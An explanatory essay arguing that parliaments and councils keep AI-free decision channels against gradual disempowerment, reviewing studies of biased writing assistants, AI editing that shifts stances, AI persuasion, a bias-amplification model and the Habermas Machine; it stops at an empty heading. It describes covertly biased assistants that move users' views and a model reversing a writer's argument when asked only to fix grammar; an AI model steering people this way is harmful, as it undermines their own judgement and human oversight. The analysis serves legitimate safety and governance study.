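# Keeping Human Decision-Making Channels Free of AI as a Safeguard Against Gradual Disempowerment

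## What an AI-free decision channel is and what it is meant to prevent

An AI-free decision channel is a way for people to gather information, discuss it and reach a decision without any artificial intelligence system mediating. The proposal concerns bodies that decide on behalf of other people, such as parliaments, councils, ministries and boards, whose members increasingly use AI tools to read and write. It is meant to guard against gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation step by step, rather than in a sudden takeover. Few institutions have built such a channel for that purpose. The nearest working precedents are computer networks with no outside connection and government disaster plans, so much of the practical case is inferred from them.

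### A budget vote

Suppose a town council has to decide whether to close a branch library to balance its budget. To find out what nearby towns did, one councillor reads the AI-written answer at the top of the search page instead of the pages below it. A filter has ranked the four hundred letters about the library in her inbox, and she reads the top thirty. Instead of the finance officer's 180-page report, she reads a three-page briefing that a language model drafted and the officer checked. One residents' group wrote in Bengali, so she relies on a machine translation. When she decides to propose shorter opening hours instead of closure, a chatbot drafts the motion. The council then debates in person for an hour and votes by a show of hands. Afterwards, software turns the recording into minutes, which next year's budget officers will use as their starting point.

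At six points, an AI system chose what the councillor saw or supplied the words, although nobody had handed the decision to a machine. Whatever is left out at one point tends to stay out at the next. If the briefing omits the option of sharing a building with the school, that option will probably not appear in anyone's motion.

The term AI mediation covers all six. It means that an AI system selects, ranks, summarises, translates, drafts or rewrites what passes between people, or recommends what they should decide. An AI-assisted channel is a path to a decision with AI mediation at one or more stages, and an AI-free channel has it at none. The hour of debate was deliberation in the ordinary sense, people exchanging reasons before they decide together, and it was entirely human. The channel was still AI-assisted because AI had mediated what the councillors read beforehand. An AI-free channel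 can use other machines, so the council can keep its spreadsheets, microphones and voting buttons.

### How it differs from human oversight

The usual safeguard against bad AI output is human oversight, in which a person checks or approves what a system has prepared. In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that, for automated decisions, "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wanted reviewers to have enough information and independence to form a view that was not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that reviewers also need permission to act on that view and the practical power to do so in the time available. Otherwise, having a human in the loop can hide the fact that the decision has in effect been delegated to the system.

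That kind of independence is hard to achieve when the reviewer starts from the AI's draft. The finance officer who checks the three-page briefing can catch a wrong figure, but to notice the missing option he would have to read the 180 pages with his own questions in mind, which is the work the briefing was meant to save him. An AI-free channel avoids this problem because there is no AI output to review. People have to find the material, decide what matters in it and write it down themselves.

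Human oversight may also decrease over time. Rey (2026), in *From Shadow to Institutional AI*, reports a talk at a meeting of US state legislatures in which Mark Egge, a self-described AI evangelist, called blanket human review outdated and argued that higher-stakes decisions should get more review. On Rey's reading, the threshold for "high stakes" would rise as the systems built up a track record, so fewer decisions would need a human reviewer each year.

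POPVOX Foundation, a US nonprofit that works with legislatures, proposes a stricter boundary. In its framework for parliamentary AI, as Rey describes it, only humans may ever vote, sign or authenticate the official record, while drafting and monitoring may become more AI-assisted. This protects the final step of a decision. The library vote would easily meet this standard because people cast the votes, even though five rounds of mediation came first. Chile's Chamber of Deputies instead requires a colour-coded declaration of AI involvement on every institutional document and gives fully automated documents no official standing. A member can use these labels to see which documents involved AI, but they don't give her other documents to read.

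### The gradual disempowerment argument

The argument for keeping some channels entirely free of AI draws on a larger claim, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out for the economy, culture and the state. Better tools and checking might be enough if errors were the only worry.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that large institutions serve human wants fairly well, though nothing guarantees this. Institutions have done so partly because people control them explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they have needed people in order to function. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this second, implicit pressure has more influence, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

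A state depends on workers to run its economy and administration, taxpayers to fund it and soldiers to defend it. It also needs most people to obey the law without being forced, because it could never police everyone. Kulveit and colleagues draw on historical work that links these needs to the spread of public schooling and political rights. A state that wanted skilled workers and a willing army had reasons to invest in its population and give it a say. Even a dictatorship has to staff its police with people, who sometimes refuse orders.

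AI weakens each of these ties. If AI systems do much of the work, tax revenue comes from AI profits, and the state has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated or productive. Automated surveillance and autonomous weapons reduce the number of people whose refusal could stop a government. Officials also become replaceable. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to replace people with AI because rival states are doing so, because it makes administration cheaper and faster, and because an AI system that stays under control does not take bribes or build its own faction.

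The formal controls can stay in place while all this happens. Elections continue and ministers still sign decisions, but in this account politicians increasingly turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass, for drafting those laws, and even to learn what the law currently is. Oversight boards continue to meet, but may need further AI systems to understand the ones they oversee. A government that no longer depends on its citizens' work or consent also risks less by ignoring them, so a vote has less influence even when officials count it honestly. The economy and culture can't be relied on to correct the state, because the same replacement is under way there and changes in each sphere affect the others. Companies that profit from AI, for instance, can spend the money on shaping policy and public opinion. If nothing interrupts the process, the population ends up unable to command resources or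 influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

This argument rests on history and incentives, and nobody has measured the process it describes. It depends heavily on whether states were responsive because they needed their citizens. The main evidence offered comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and so have less need to tax. Such states often do grow more independent of their citizens. Norway, however, was a settled democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may outlast the dependence that helped create them, which would make it more worthwhile to protect them early. Or Norway may have stayed democratic only because it still taxes its people heavily and needs them to work.

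One can also doubt how well present institutions serve people. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that these institutions satisfy human wants to some degree, and a reader who thinks parliaments mostly serve the rich will see less in them to preserve.

An AI-free channel addresses only the part of the argument about lawmakers and their advisers. It would preserve a way for people to work out among themselves which laws to pass, how to write them and what the law is. It does nothing about tax revenue, jobs or armies, and it would have to survive competition from bodies that use AI to decide faster.

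### How far mediation has gone

AI use is now normal in parliaments. In May 2026, the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments, gathered officials from 23 of them in Rome. The IPU's summary of that meeting, *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), says that 88% of parliaments report using AI. This figure comes from preliminary data for the IPU's World e-Parliament Report. The final report, launched in November, is based on a survey of 118 chambers in 89 countries, according to Rey (2026) in *Governance, Data, Technology*. The 88% figure shows how widely parliaments have adopted AI, but not how much of what a member reads has passed through a model.

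A survey by COSAC, the conference of European affairs committees from the parliaments of EU countries, gives a better idea of what the tools do. Of the 36 chambers that answered for COSAC's *45th Bi-annual Report* of March 2026, 27 had bought or built AI tools, four were considering it and five had no plans to. The uses they reported match the library vote quite closely.

| Point in the library vote | Corresponding use in parliaments | Chambers reporting it to COSAC |
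|---|---|---|
| Search | Research and information retrieval | 16 |
| Briefing and draft motion | Drafting or summarising documents | 18 |
| Translation | Translation or multilingual access | 14 |
| Minutes | Transcription of sittings | 11 |
| Inbox | Managing citizens' correspondence | 0 |

Thirty chambers answered the question about purposes. The transcription count comes from free-text remarks by 19 of them and is probably low. Some chambers also use AI in the legislative work itself. Both French chambers sort and classify amendments with it, and the Italian Senate has a program that helps to analyse, edit and partly process them. Asked about the main risks, 26 of 33 chambers named accuracy or reliability. That concern is reasonable, but it differs from the one Kulveit and colleagues raise, because a briefing tool that never made a mistake would resolve it and lead members to rely on the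 tool more.

COSAC's zero for correspondence covers only the tools that parliaments provide, and members have their own. The IPU summary describes "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff or members use without their institution's approval or knowledge, as pervasive and growing. Some members buy tools with their parliamentary allowances, outside any institutional contract. Official counts therefore understate AI mediation by an unknown amount, and a parliament that wanted to declare one of its channels AI-free would not currently know which tools it had to remove.

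There is limited evidence of this unofficial use in Britain. Davey (2026), in *The Slop Gap*, an essay on a Labour-linked blog, cites a finding by *The Economist* that AI generates one in ten words spoken in Parliament, though this second-hand figure is best treated as a rough indication. She also recounts how the prime minister's office had to issue a statement after a photograph showed a special adviser editing a speech with ChatGPT. Davey's own concern is the letters MPs receive. Writing to an MP used to take time and some knowledge of government. AI has removed much of that effort, and Parliament faces a surge of letters as a result. An office that receives several times as much post with the same staff has an obvious reason to let software read it first.

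The evidence for governments is less precise than for parliaments. PSA Parliaments (2026), a group within the UK's Political Studies Association, reports an assessment by the Westminster Foundation for Democracy and POPVOX Foundation that executives are often early adopters of AI for designing policy, delivering services and enforcing rules, while legislatures lag in their ability to scrutinise those tools. This is a general judgement, with no figure comparable to the 88%. If it is right, members of parliament are often examining proposals that AI has already helped to shape, whether or not they use AI in their own offices.

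### Three jobs for the channel

An institution might want an AI-free channel to fall back on when its usual way of working fails or can no longer be trusted. One parliament at the Rome meeting reported that a provider had switched off its model two weeks earlier, and that staff had to find, test and validate a replacement at short notice. Switching to another model was sensible because the problem was limited to one supplier. It would not help if members doubted every available model, or if an attack had taken down the network that all the models run on.

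The channel could also preserve skills. The officials in Rome worried about how new parliamentary staff will learn procedure once AI has taken over the routine tasks that used to teach it. Losing an ability because a machine has taken over its practice is called deskilling. A clerk who has never summarised a long report unaided will not do it well in an emergency. Regular work in an AI-free channel would give her that practice, though she would work more slowly on those days.

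Lastly, an AI-free channel could provide a baseline for judging AI-assisted decisions. Suppose the council follows its software's budget advice 95% of the time. That share measures its reliance on AI, but no one can tell from it alone whether the councillors are deferring to the software or simply agree with good advice. To find out, someone has to judge the same question without seeing the advice, which is close to what the Joint Committee asked of a reviewer. A difference between the two results would not prove the AI-assisted one worse, and two groups of people will differ somewhat anyway. A pattern would mean little without a series of comparisons.

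These jobs have different requirements, so a channel built for one may fail at another. For a comparison, both channels must consider the same question without seeing each other's work, so the institution has to do the work for some decisions twice. Practice requires frequent use but no duplication, since clerks can learn on decisions that the institution makes only once. A fallback can go unused for months, but a written procedure may not be enough once the people who remember how to follow it have retired.

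## How AI mediation shifts what a group decides

No one has yet measured how AI mediation changes the votes of a parliament, a council or a cabinet. Researchers have instead run experiments on people who write and read with AI, compared human-written and AI-written reviews of scientific papers, and tested how models change texts they edit. Several large experiments have found that AI can influence individuals, at least in the short term. The claim that this influence carries over to group decisions rests mostly on a mathematical model.

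### Writing with a biased assistant

Writing assistants, like the chatbot that drafted the councillor's motion, have been studied for longer than most other kinds of AI mediation. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, built on the early language model GPT-3, that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society when helping one group of writers, and that it is bad when helping another. Afterwards, 500 judges rated what the posts argued, and the writers answered a survey about their own views. Both the posts and the survey answers leaned towards the assistant's side.

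When a writer argued firmly for the opposite view, GPT-3's suggestions tended to follow the writer, so the team had to insert a second hidden instruction before the writer's latest sentence to keep the suggestions biased. Suggestions from an ordinary assistant without such instructions probably favor one side less strongly.

Several of the same researchers later ran a larger test. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people, for which the team registered its methods in advance. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some of them with autocomplete suggestions that always favoured it. Those who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. *AI autocomplete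 suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) adds that the shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggested words.

A third group read the assistant's arguments as a list before they started to write, and their views moved less. Reading the arguments therefore can't explain the whole effect, and writing with the suggestions seems to add to it. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, or infer their opinions from it. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations. A chatbot that helps the councillor write her motion could therefore influence her more than a briefing containing the same arguments would.

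The second experiment addressed the possible objection that the groups had differed from the start. The team recorded the views of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who wrote with the biased assistant shifted from their earlier answers in the direction of its bias, while those who wrote alone did not. Telling some participants about the bias, either before or straight after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. About three quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

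This result casts doubt on labels such as the colour codes in Chile's Chamber of Deputies. The participants were told that the tool was biased, which is more than a label would tell them, and it made no difference. Warnings may work better when they give people a reason to see the tool as an opponent. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that Americans were less open to a chatbot's corrections of their misconceptions when they thought it leaned towards the other party. But that study used conversations, in which people can argue back, and a clerk who labels a document will rarely know which way the tool leans.

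Both writing studies measured attitudes soon after people had written, so nobody knows whether the half-point shift fades within a week or grows over months of daily use. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* gives some reason to think a bias can persist, since it describes people repeating a system's errors after they stop using it.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI assistant's suggestions influence what people write. They had 19 people write with an opinionated assistant, then replayed each person's session and asked what they had been thinking at each point. They also analysed the logs of 1,291 other sessions. Suggestions often appeared before people had worked out what they wanted to say. Writers then spent much of their effort reading suggestions and deciding whether they agreed, and they took topics from the ones they liked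 and developed them in their own words. Topics that appeared in the suggestions were much more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers allowed for text that writers had copied directly. The writers felt fully in control because they could always change the text.

So if the chatbot's first suggestion to the councillor is about opening hours, her motion probably will be too, and she will think the idea was her own. Mor Naaman, a co-author of all three studies, told Science News that he now asks AI for help only after he has written down his own thoughts.

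### When nobody intends a bias

Researchers deliberately biased the tools in these experiments, whereas a parliament would presumably use an ordinary assistant to tidy up its texts. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of editing on 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each essay came with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. The team gave three current models the original essays and the same comments, then compared their revisions with the students'. The models made larger changes than the students did, and their changes mostly went in the same direction, while the students' varied. The models altered the meaning even when asked only to correct the grammar. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America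 was not ready for them. In correcting the grammar, a model reversed this claim, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

In a second test, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 could use a chatbot as they liked. Essays by people who let it write most of the text were 68.9% more likely to take no side than essays by people without a chatbot. This figure is uncertain because the heavy-use group had fewer than thirty people. They had also chosen to rely on the chatbot, so they may have cared less about the question to begin with. People who used it only to look things up or get advice wrote essays much like the unaided ones.

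A much larger study, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite about strength of opinion. In it, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. An AI model then wrote its own version from the person's paragraph, bullet points or numerical rating alone, and the person could edit that version until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing how they were written. They rated the AI-assisted writers' views as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and the writers themselves as 7.8 points more confident. They also judged these writers to be less angry, more optimistic and much better educated.

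The two findings may be compatible, because Röttger and colleagues gave the model a position to defend, while the heavy users in the happiness study could let it answer the whole question for them. If so, a motion that AI drafts from a member's instructions would tend to be more emphatic than she is, and a briefing it drafts from an open question would tend to be more noncommittal than one written by an expert. Nobody has tested this on parliamentary documents.

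The writers in the British study could edit the AI's version, but did so in only 23% of cases, usually lightly, and preferred it to their own in 63%. About half of those who preferred it said that it reflected their opinion better. Yet when asked in general terms, most said they would not want AI to make their politics look more extreme. A pop-up warning about this effect changed neither how often people edited nor which version they preferred. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly help either. Röttger and colleagues cut the exaggeration by about half by generating several versions and picking the one that a specially trained model predicted would be closest to the writer's stance. Fewer writers then preferred the AI's text, 49% instead of 59%, probably because it also made them sound less clear and confident. A company that sells writing tools therefore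 has little reason to fix the problem.

A member whose name is on a motion has more at stake than a paid volunteer and might edit more carefully. The low editing rate is still a poor sign for human oversight.

In a game with real money, readers entrusted more of it to AI-assisted writers than to unassisted ones. AI-assisted paragraphs also changed readers' political views slightly more than human ones did, but they were not significantly more persuasive when the AI had barely changed how the writer came across.

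AI assistance also made writers seem more alike. It changed readers' impressions of weak writers most, so ratings of how confident people sounded moved closer together. All three models in the study shifted impressions in much the same directions, so a council would not get much variety by letting each member choose a different tool. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) compared 60 Indian and 58 American writers, some of whom used AI autocomplete. Indian participants who used it wrote more like Americans and described their own food and festivals as an outsider might. Residents who use such a tool to write to the council may lose some of the cultural detail that made their letters worth reading.

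AI also influences members through what they read. The councillor in the library vote began with the AI answer at the top of a search page. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment on four publicly debated topics. People who saw an AI summary shifted their attitudes and policy support towards its position, compared with people who saw none. A summary at the top of the page affected attitudes more than one in the middle, but had no greater effect on policy support.

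### From opinions to decisions

A changed opinion doesn't always lead to a changed decision. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) asked 672 people to use an autocomplete tool to write assessments of a man and a woman for a job as a financial analyst. People offered the woman a lower salary than the man when the tool's suggestions about her were neutral or stereotypically feminine, but not when they used words such as "analytical" and "decisive". The choice of whom to hire moved in the same direction, but not by enough to rule out chance. This suggests that AI may have more effect on decisions about amounts, such as how much a council spends on a library, than on either-or decisions, such as whether to close it.

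The result was arguably fairer, so outside influence on a decision is not always harmful. However, the participants had not chosen this influence and were largely unaware of it. The experiment also required them to look at suggestions at least eight times, whereas ordinary users could skip them.

The closest thing to field evidence comes from scientific peer review, where experts score papers to help a conference decide which to accept. The International Conference on Learning Representations received about 75,000 reviews for its 2026 meeting, and detection software classed 21% of them as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of the same work, using some 9,000 papers that had one fully human review and one fully AI-generated review. The AI-generated reviews scored papers a full point higher on average. They also focused less on whether a paper was clear and important, and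 more on whether others could reproduce the results or use the method at scale.

These reviewers had reason to be careful, because senior colleagues could see their names. But reviewers who hand the job to a chatbot may be more lenient or less interested in general, which could explain some of the extra point. Detection software also makes mistakes. The comparison is still useful for a parliament, because it concerns experts doing real work and because the criteria changed as well as the scores. A committee that checked only for factual errors would miss a change in criteria.

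Chatbots can also argue with people directly, which matters if lobbyists use them to write to members, or if members consult them before a vote. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with a total of 18,978 text conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader and rated it again. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had picked the topics and been paid to prepare. They moved people by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, while AI moved people by about 13 points. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

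Coaching the debaters on how the AI had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The AI did no better than the coached debaters once it was limited to human speed and length. The debaters had taken about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. The AI's advantage apparently came from how much information it could supply in the time available. This suggests that a spoken debate with equal speaking time is a fairly good defence, though it can't help with members who were persuaded before they arrived.

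Persuading people is different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots talk to British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most did not gain the most signatures, and the two effects were almost uncorrelated. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

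The half a point that Williams-Ceci and colleagues found should therefore not be converted into a number of changed votes. A tool that barely changes what members think could still make them more willing to act on what they already believe, and the reverse is possible too. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also note that they paid people to talk to the chatbot, and that it may be hard to hold people's attention for that long outside a survey. This matters less for a councillor who chooses to open a chatbot several times a day.

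### How a small bias spreads through a group

Groups can absorb a good deal of individual error because people's mistakes partly cancel out, as when one councillor overestimates the library's running costs and another underestimates them. This no longer works if everyone's AI tools push in the same direction. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) try to measure that push and work out its effect as people keep exchanging messages that carry it. They study AI used for everyday editing and explaining, rather than the systems others have built specifically to help groups find common ground.

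The team took human-written arguments and social media posts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. It asked nine models from five families to improve the posts or turn the arguments into posts, while keeping the writer's voice and meaning. Software then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with texts whose stance people had already labelled. The bias was the edited text's score minus the original's. In the main analysis, the team excluded edits that switched to the opposite side of the question, because it assumed a writer would reject them.

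Posts edited by Gemma 3, a Google model that the team examined closely, showed a measurable bias on every topic, always "in favour" except on atheism. The other models behaved similarly, apart from a few topics where the bias was too small to distinguish from chance. A model's stated opinion only moderately predicts how it will edit. When asked about atheism, the models tended to express a positive view, yet their edits made posts about it more negative. A parliament that vetted a tool by questioning it about politics could miss this kind of editing bias. The software used to score bias agreed with the human labels on only about 87% of the social media posts, and the team did not have people check the edits for bias.

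A company's instructions can introduce a bias too. On the social network X, the "Explain this post" feature has the AI model Grok add background to a user's post, following instructions that X has published. Tsirtsis and colleagues used these instructions to generate 1,170 statements about 78 posts on abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. Of Grok's statements about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post and 10% opposed it. Most of its statements about pro-life posts supported the post, and only 4% opposed it.

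The team then removed each of the four guidelines in the instructions in turn. Only one significantly increased the bias, a line that asks for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Without it, no significant bias remained. The posts dated from 2016 and covered a single topic, so the result may not extend to everything Grok explains, but it shows that a single line of instructions can bias its explanations. Any tool that summarises documents for a parliament will run on similar instructions, which few members will ever read.

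To see what such biases do to a group, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of how people influence each other, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person has an opinion between 0 and 1 and updates it in rounds. The new opinion is a weighted average of the person's own starting opinion and what other people now seem to think. The weight on the starting opinion, s, measures stubbornness:

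new opinion = s × (starting opinion) + (1 − s) × (average of what others seem to think)

The AI changes how opinions seem to others by turning each opinion x into mx + (1 − m)v before they see it. Here v is the position the AI pulls every opinion towards, and m, between 0 and 1, is the share of the original opinion that remains. If m is 0.8, the opinion a reader sees is four fifths the writer's and one fifth v.

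Suppose s = 0.3, m = 0.8 and v = 0.7, and the group's average opinion starts at 0.5. Each person's new opinion is then 30% their own starting opinion, 56% what the others really think and 14% the AI's position. The AI therefore works like an unseen extra member who speaks to everyone in every round and always holds the opinion 0.7.

Passing the starting opinions through the AI once raises their average from 0.5 to 0.54, a one-off bias of 0.04. In the first round, people give the AI's version only 70% of the weight, so the group's average rises to 0.528. In the second round, they pass on opinions that have already shifted, and the AI shifts them again. The average reaches about 0.544, then 0.552, and settles near 0.564. The total shift of about 0.064 is about 60% larger than the one-off bias.

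There is a formula for the end point, provided that everyone is equally stubborn and that influence is balanced, so that each person has as much influence on the others as they have on him or her:

final shift = one-off bias × (1 − s) / (s + (1 − s)(1 − m))

In the example, that is 0.04 × 0.7 / 0.44. The result depends heavily on how stubborn people are.

| Stubbornness s | Final shift when the one-off bias is 0.04 and m = 0.8 | Multiple of the one-off bias |
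|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.129 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.064 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.016 | 0.4 |

With these numbers, the group amplifies the bias if s is below about 0.44 and dampens it otherwise. Members who vote on party lines are presumably near the bottom of the table, but they may be much closer to the top on a technical clause that nobody has thought about.

Weakening the AI's pull reduces the final shift proportionally less than it reduces the one-off bias. If m rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the one-off bias falls by three quarters, to 0.01, but the final shift falls by only about two thirds, to 0.021. A bias too small for anyone to spot in a single document can therefore still matter.

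The formula leaves out a lot, so Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on real social networks, mainly one from Twitter with about 80,000 users. They used the biases they had measured in Gemma 3 and let only some users edit their posts with it. On abortion, the average opinion moved in the direction of the model's bias, and moved further when more people used the AI or people were less stubborn. The shift was largest when the population was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side. In a parliament split that closely, a few changed votes would decide the matter.

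When 60% of users edited their posts with AI, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. This is the most extreme result and should not be taken as typical. In the simple formula, the multiple cannot exceed (1 − s)/s, where s is the weight people give their own starting opinion. That limit is 2.3 when s is 0.3, and reaching 8.9 would require s to be only about 0.1. Even a large multiple of a very small bias can be a small shift.

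The network, stubbornness and starting opinions in these simulations bear little resemblance to those in a legislature. A council has a dozen members who know each other and can ask what someone meant, which ought to correct some of the distortion. They also learn new facts, which the model leaves out. However, some of its assumptions lead it to understate the distortion. It takes people's starting opinions as given, but if a member formed hers by reading an AI summary, her stubbornness will preserve the bias instead of resisting it.

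With that caution, the formula gives an estimate of how much the council's hour of face-to-face debate reduces the shift. Suppose the councillors exchange AI-mediated messages until their average settles at 0.564, then hold one round of discussion without AI. Each councillor again gives some weight to their starting opinion, but the colleagues they listen to have already shifted. The shift falls from 0.064 to about 0.045, so most of it remains. Removing AI from a random half of all the messages reduces the shift slightly more, to 0.038. To avoid the shift entirely, the councillors would have to keep AI out from the first exchange of views.

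## What AI mediation adds to deliberation

If AI were kept out from the first exchange of views, the councillors would also lose whatever it could contribute there. Its supporters think it could contribute a lot, especially by helping people whom ordinary deliberation leaves out. So far, the best evidence covers one narrow task, writing a statement that a divided group can accept. Translation, writing help and error-checking have obvious uses but have been studied much less.

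### The case for AI mediation

The political scientist James Fishkin argued that it is hard for a democracy to combine equal voice, mass participation and careful thought. Elections achieve the first two. A citizens' assembly, in which a small group of randomly chosen people studies an issue and recommends a policy, achieves equality and careful thought but leaves almost everyone out. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, an essay from the makers of an AI mediator at Google DeepMind, argues that language models could ease this conflict because they can read and combine far more contributions than human staff can. It opens with the US system for allocating donated kidneys, where public consultation produced a formula that doctors and patient groups praised but took 20 years to do so.

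AI mediation also has more ordinary benefits. Without machine translation, the councillor could not have read the letter in Bengali. Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Deliberation*, note that AI translation makes multilingual assemblies cheaper, and cite research suggesting that women get a more equal hearing when AI runs the discussion. Writing help could also give a more equal hearing to residents who struggle to put a case in writing, since readers' impressions improved most for weak writers in the British study by Röttger and colleagues. But Ohren and colleagues also note that software that enforces standard grammar can push out storytelling and other ways of speaking that a good human facilitator would welcome.

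AI can also help with drafting. When clerks are tired, a model can search a long bill for references to a clause that an amendment has deleted. But one of the models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested reversed a student's argument while correcting the grammar, so a fair trial of a drafting tool would have to count the errors it adds as well as those it catches.

### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiments, which involved 5,734 British adults. The system they tested, the Habermas Machine, ran on Chinchilla, a language model now several generations old. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

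Suppose five councillors used it to discuss the library. Each would first write a paragraph giving her opinion in private. One model would draft many group statements, and a second would predict from each councillor's paragraph how she would rank them. The system would then use the predicted rankings to run a simulated election, with a counting method that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. The councillors would rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner, again in private. The system would write new drafts in response, and the councillors would vote again and choose between the old winner and the new one. The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question.

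To compare the machine with human mediators, the team formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. These mediators received training and a bonus for every statement their group preferred to the machine's. Groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the team adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the group's opinions.

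The human mediators were amateurs, so this result is little evidence of how the machine would compare with an experienced committee clerk. A more recent experiment, *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), also recruits its human mediators from an online panel. The machine's clearer advantage is speed, since it took seconds where people took minutes.

Members of the same group also moved closer to agreement. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Across three sets of groups with a total of 1,692 members, average agreement rose by about eight points. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Another 372 people only read and rated each other's opinions, and their groups did not converge.

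However, groups also converged in the rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that the procedure matters more than the use of AI. People write down their views privately, and someone then drafts a text for all of them to judge. A council could do the same in an AI-free channel with a clerk as the drafter, though the clerk would be slower and could handle fewer people.

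The team then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the British population on age, gender, ethnicity, class and region. On five of nine questions, there was some evidence that opinions moved in the same direction across groups. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. A politically biased model could produce the same pattern, so Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that saw more statements favouring one side had moved further towards it. They found no significant link. This offers some reassurance, but every group used the same machine, so comparing groups could miss a bias that moved them all equally.

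### Whether agreement is the right goal

Some critics object to the machine's purpose. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's point that Habermas did not want deliberation to aim at consensus. A system that searches for the text most people will endorse may find one before they have worked out what they disagree about. In the library debate, for example, people might agree on a statement about the value of reading without deciding how to balance the budget.

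Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record disagreement, and that people may endorse it because it describes the dispute fairly. That is a reasonable defence, but somebody still has to decide how the machine weighs opinions. The makers note in their essay that changing the vote-counting rule could give minorities more influence. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suspect that participants trusted the machine partly because they thought it was objective and misunderstood design choices such as the ranking method. If so, telling people how it works might reduce the agreement it produces.

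It is also unclear what to measure. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* criticises the experiments for not recording how participants' attitudes to each other changed, which matters for councillors who have to work together for years. Satisfaction scores are not much help. In an experiment reported in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three divided money between charities, and participants were about equally satisfied and felt about equally heard with and without an AI facilitator. Even *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), which favours the technology, recommends that developers test for the quality of deliberation instead of user satisfaction.

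### Who talks to whom

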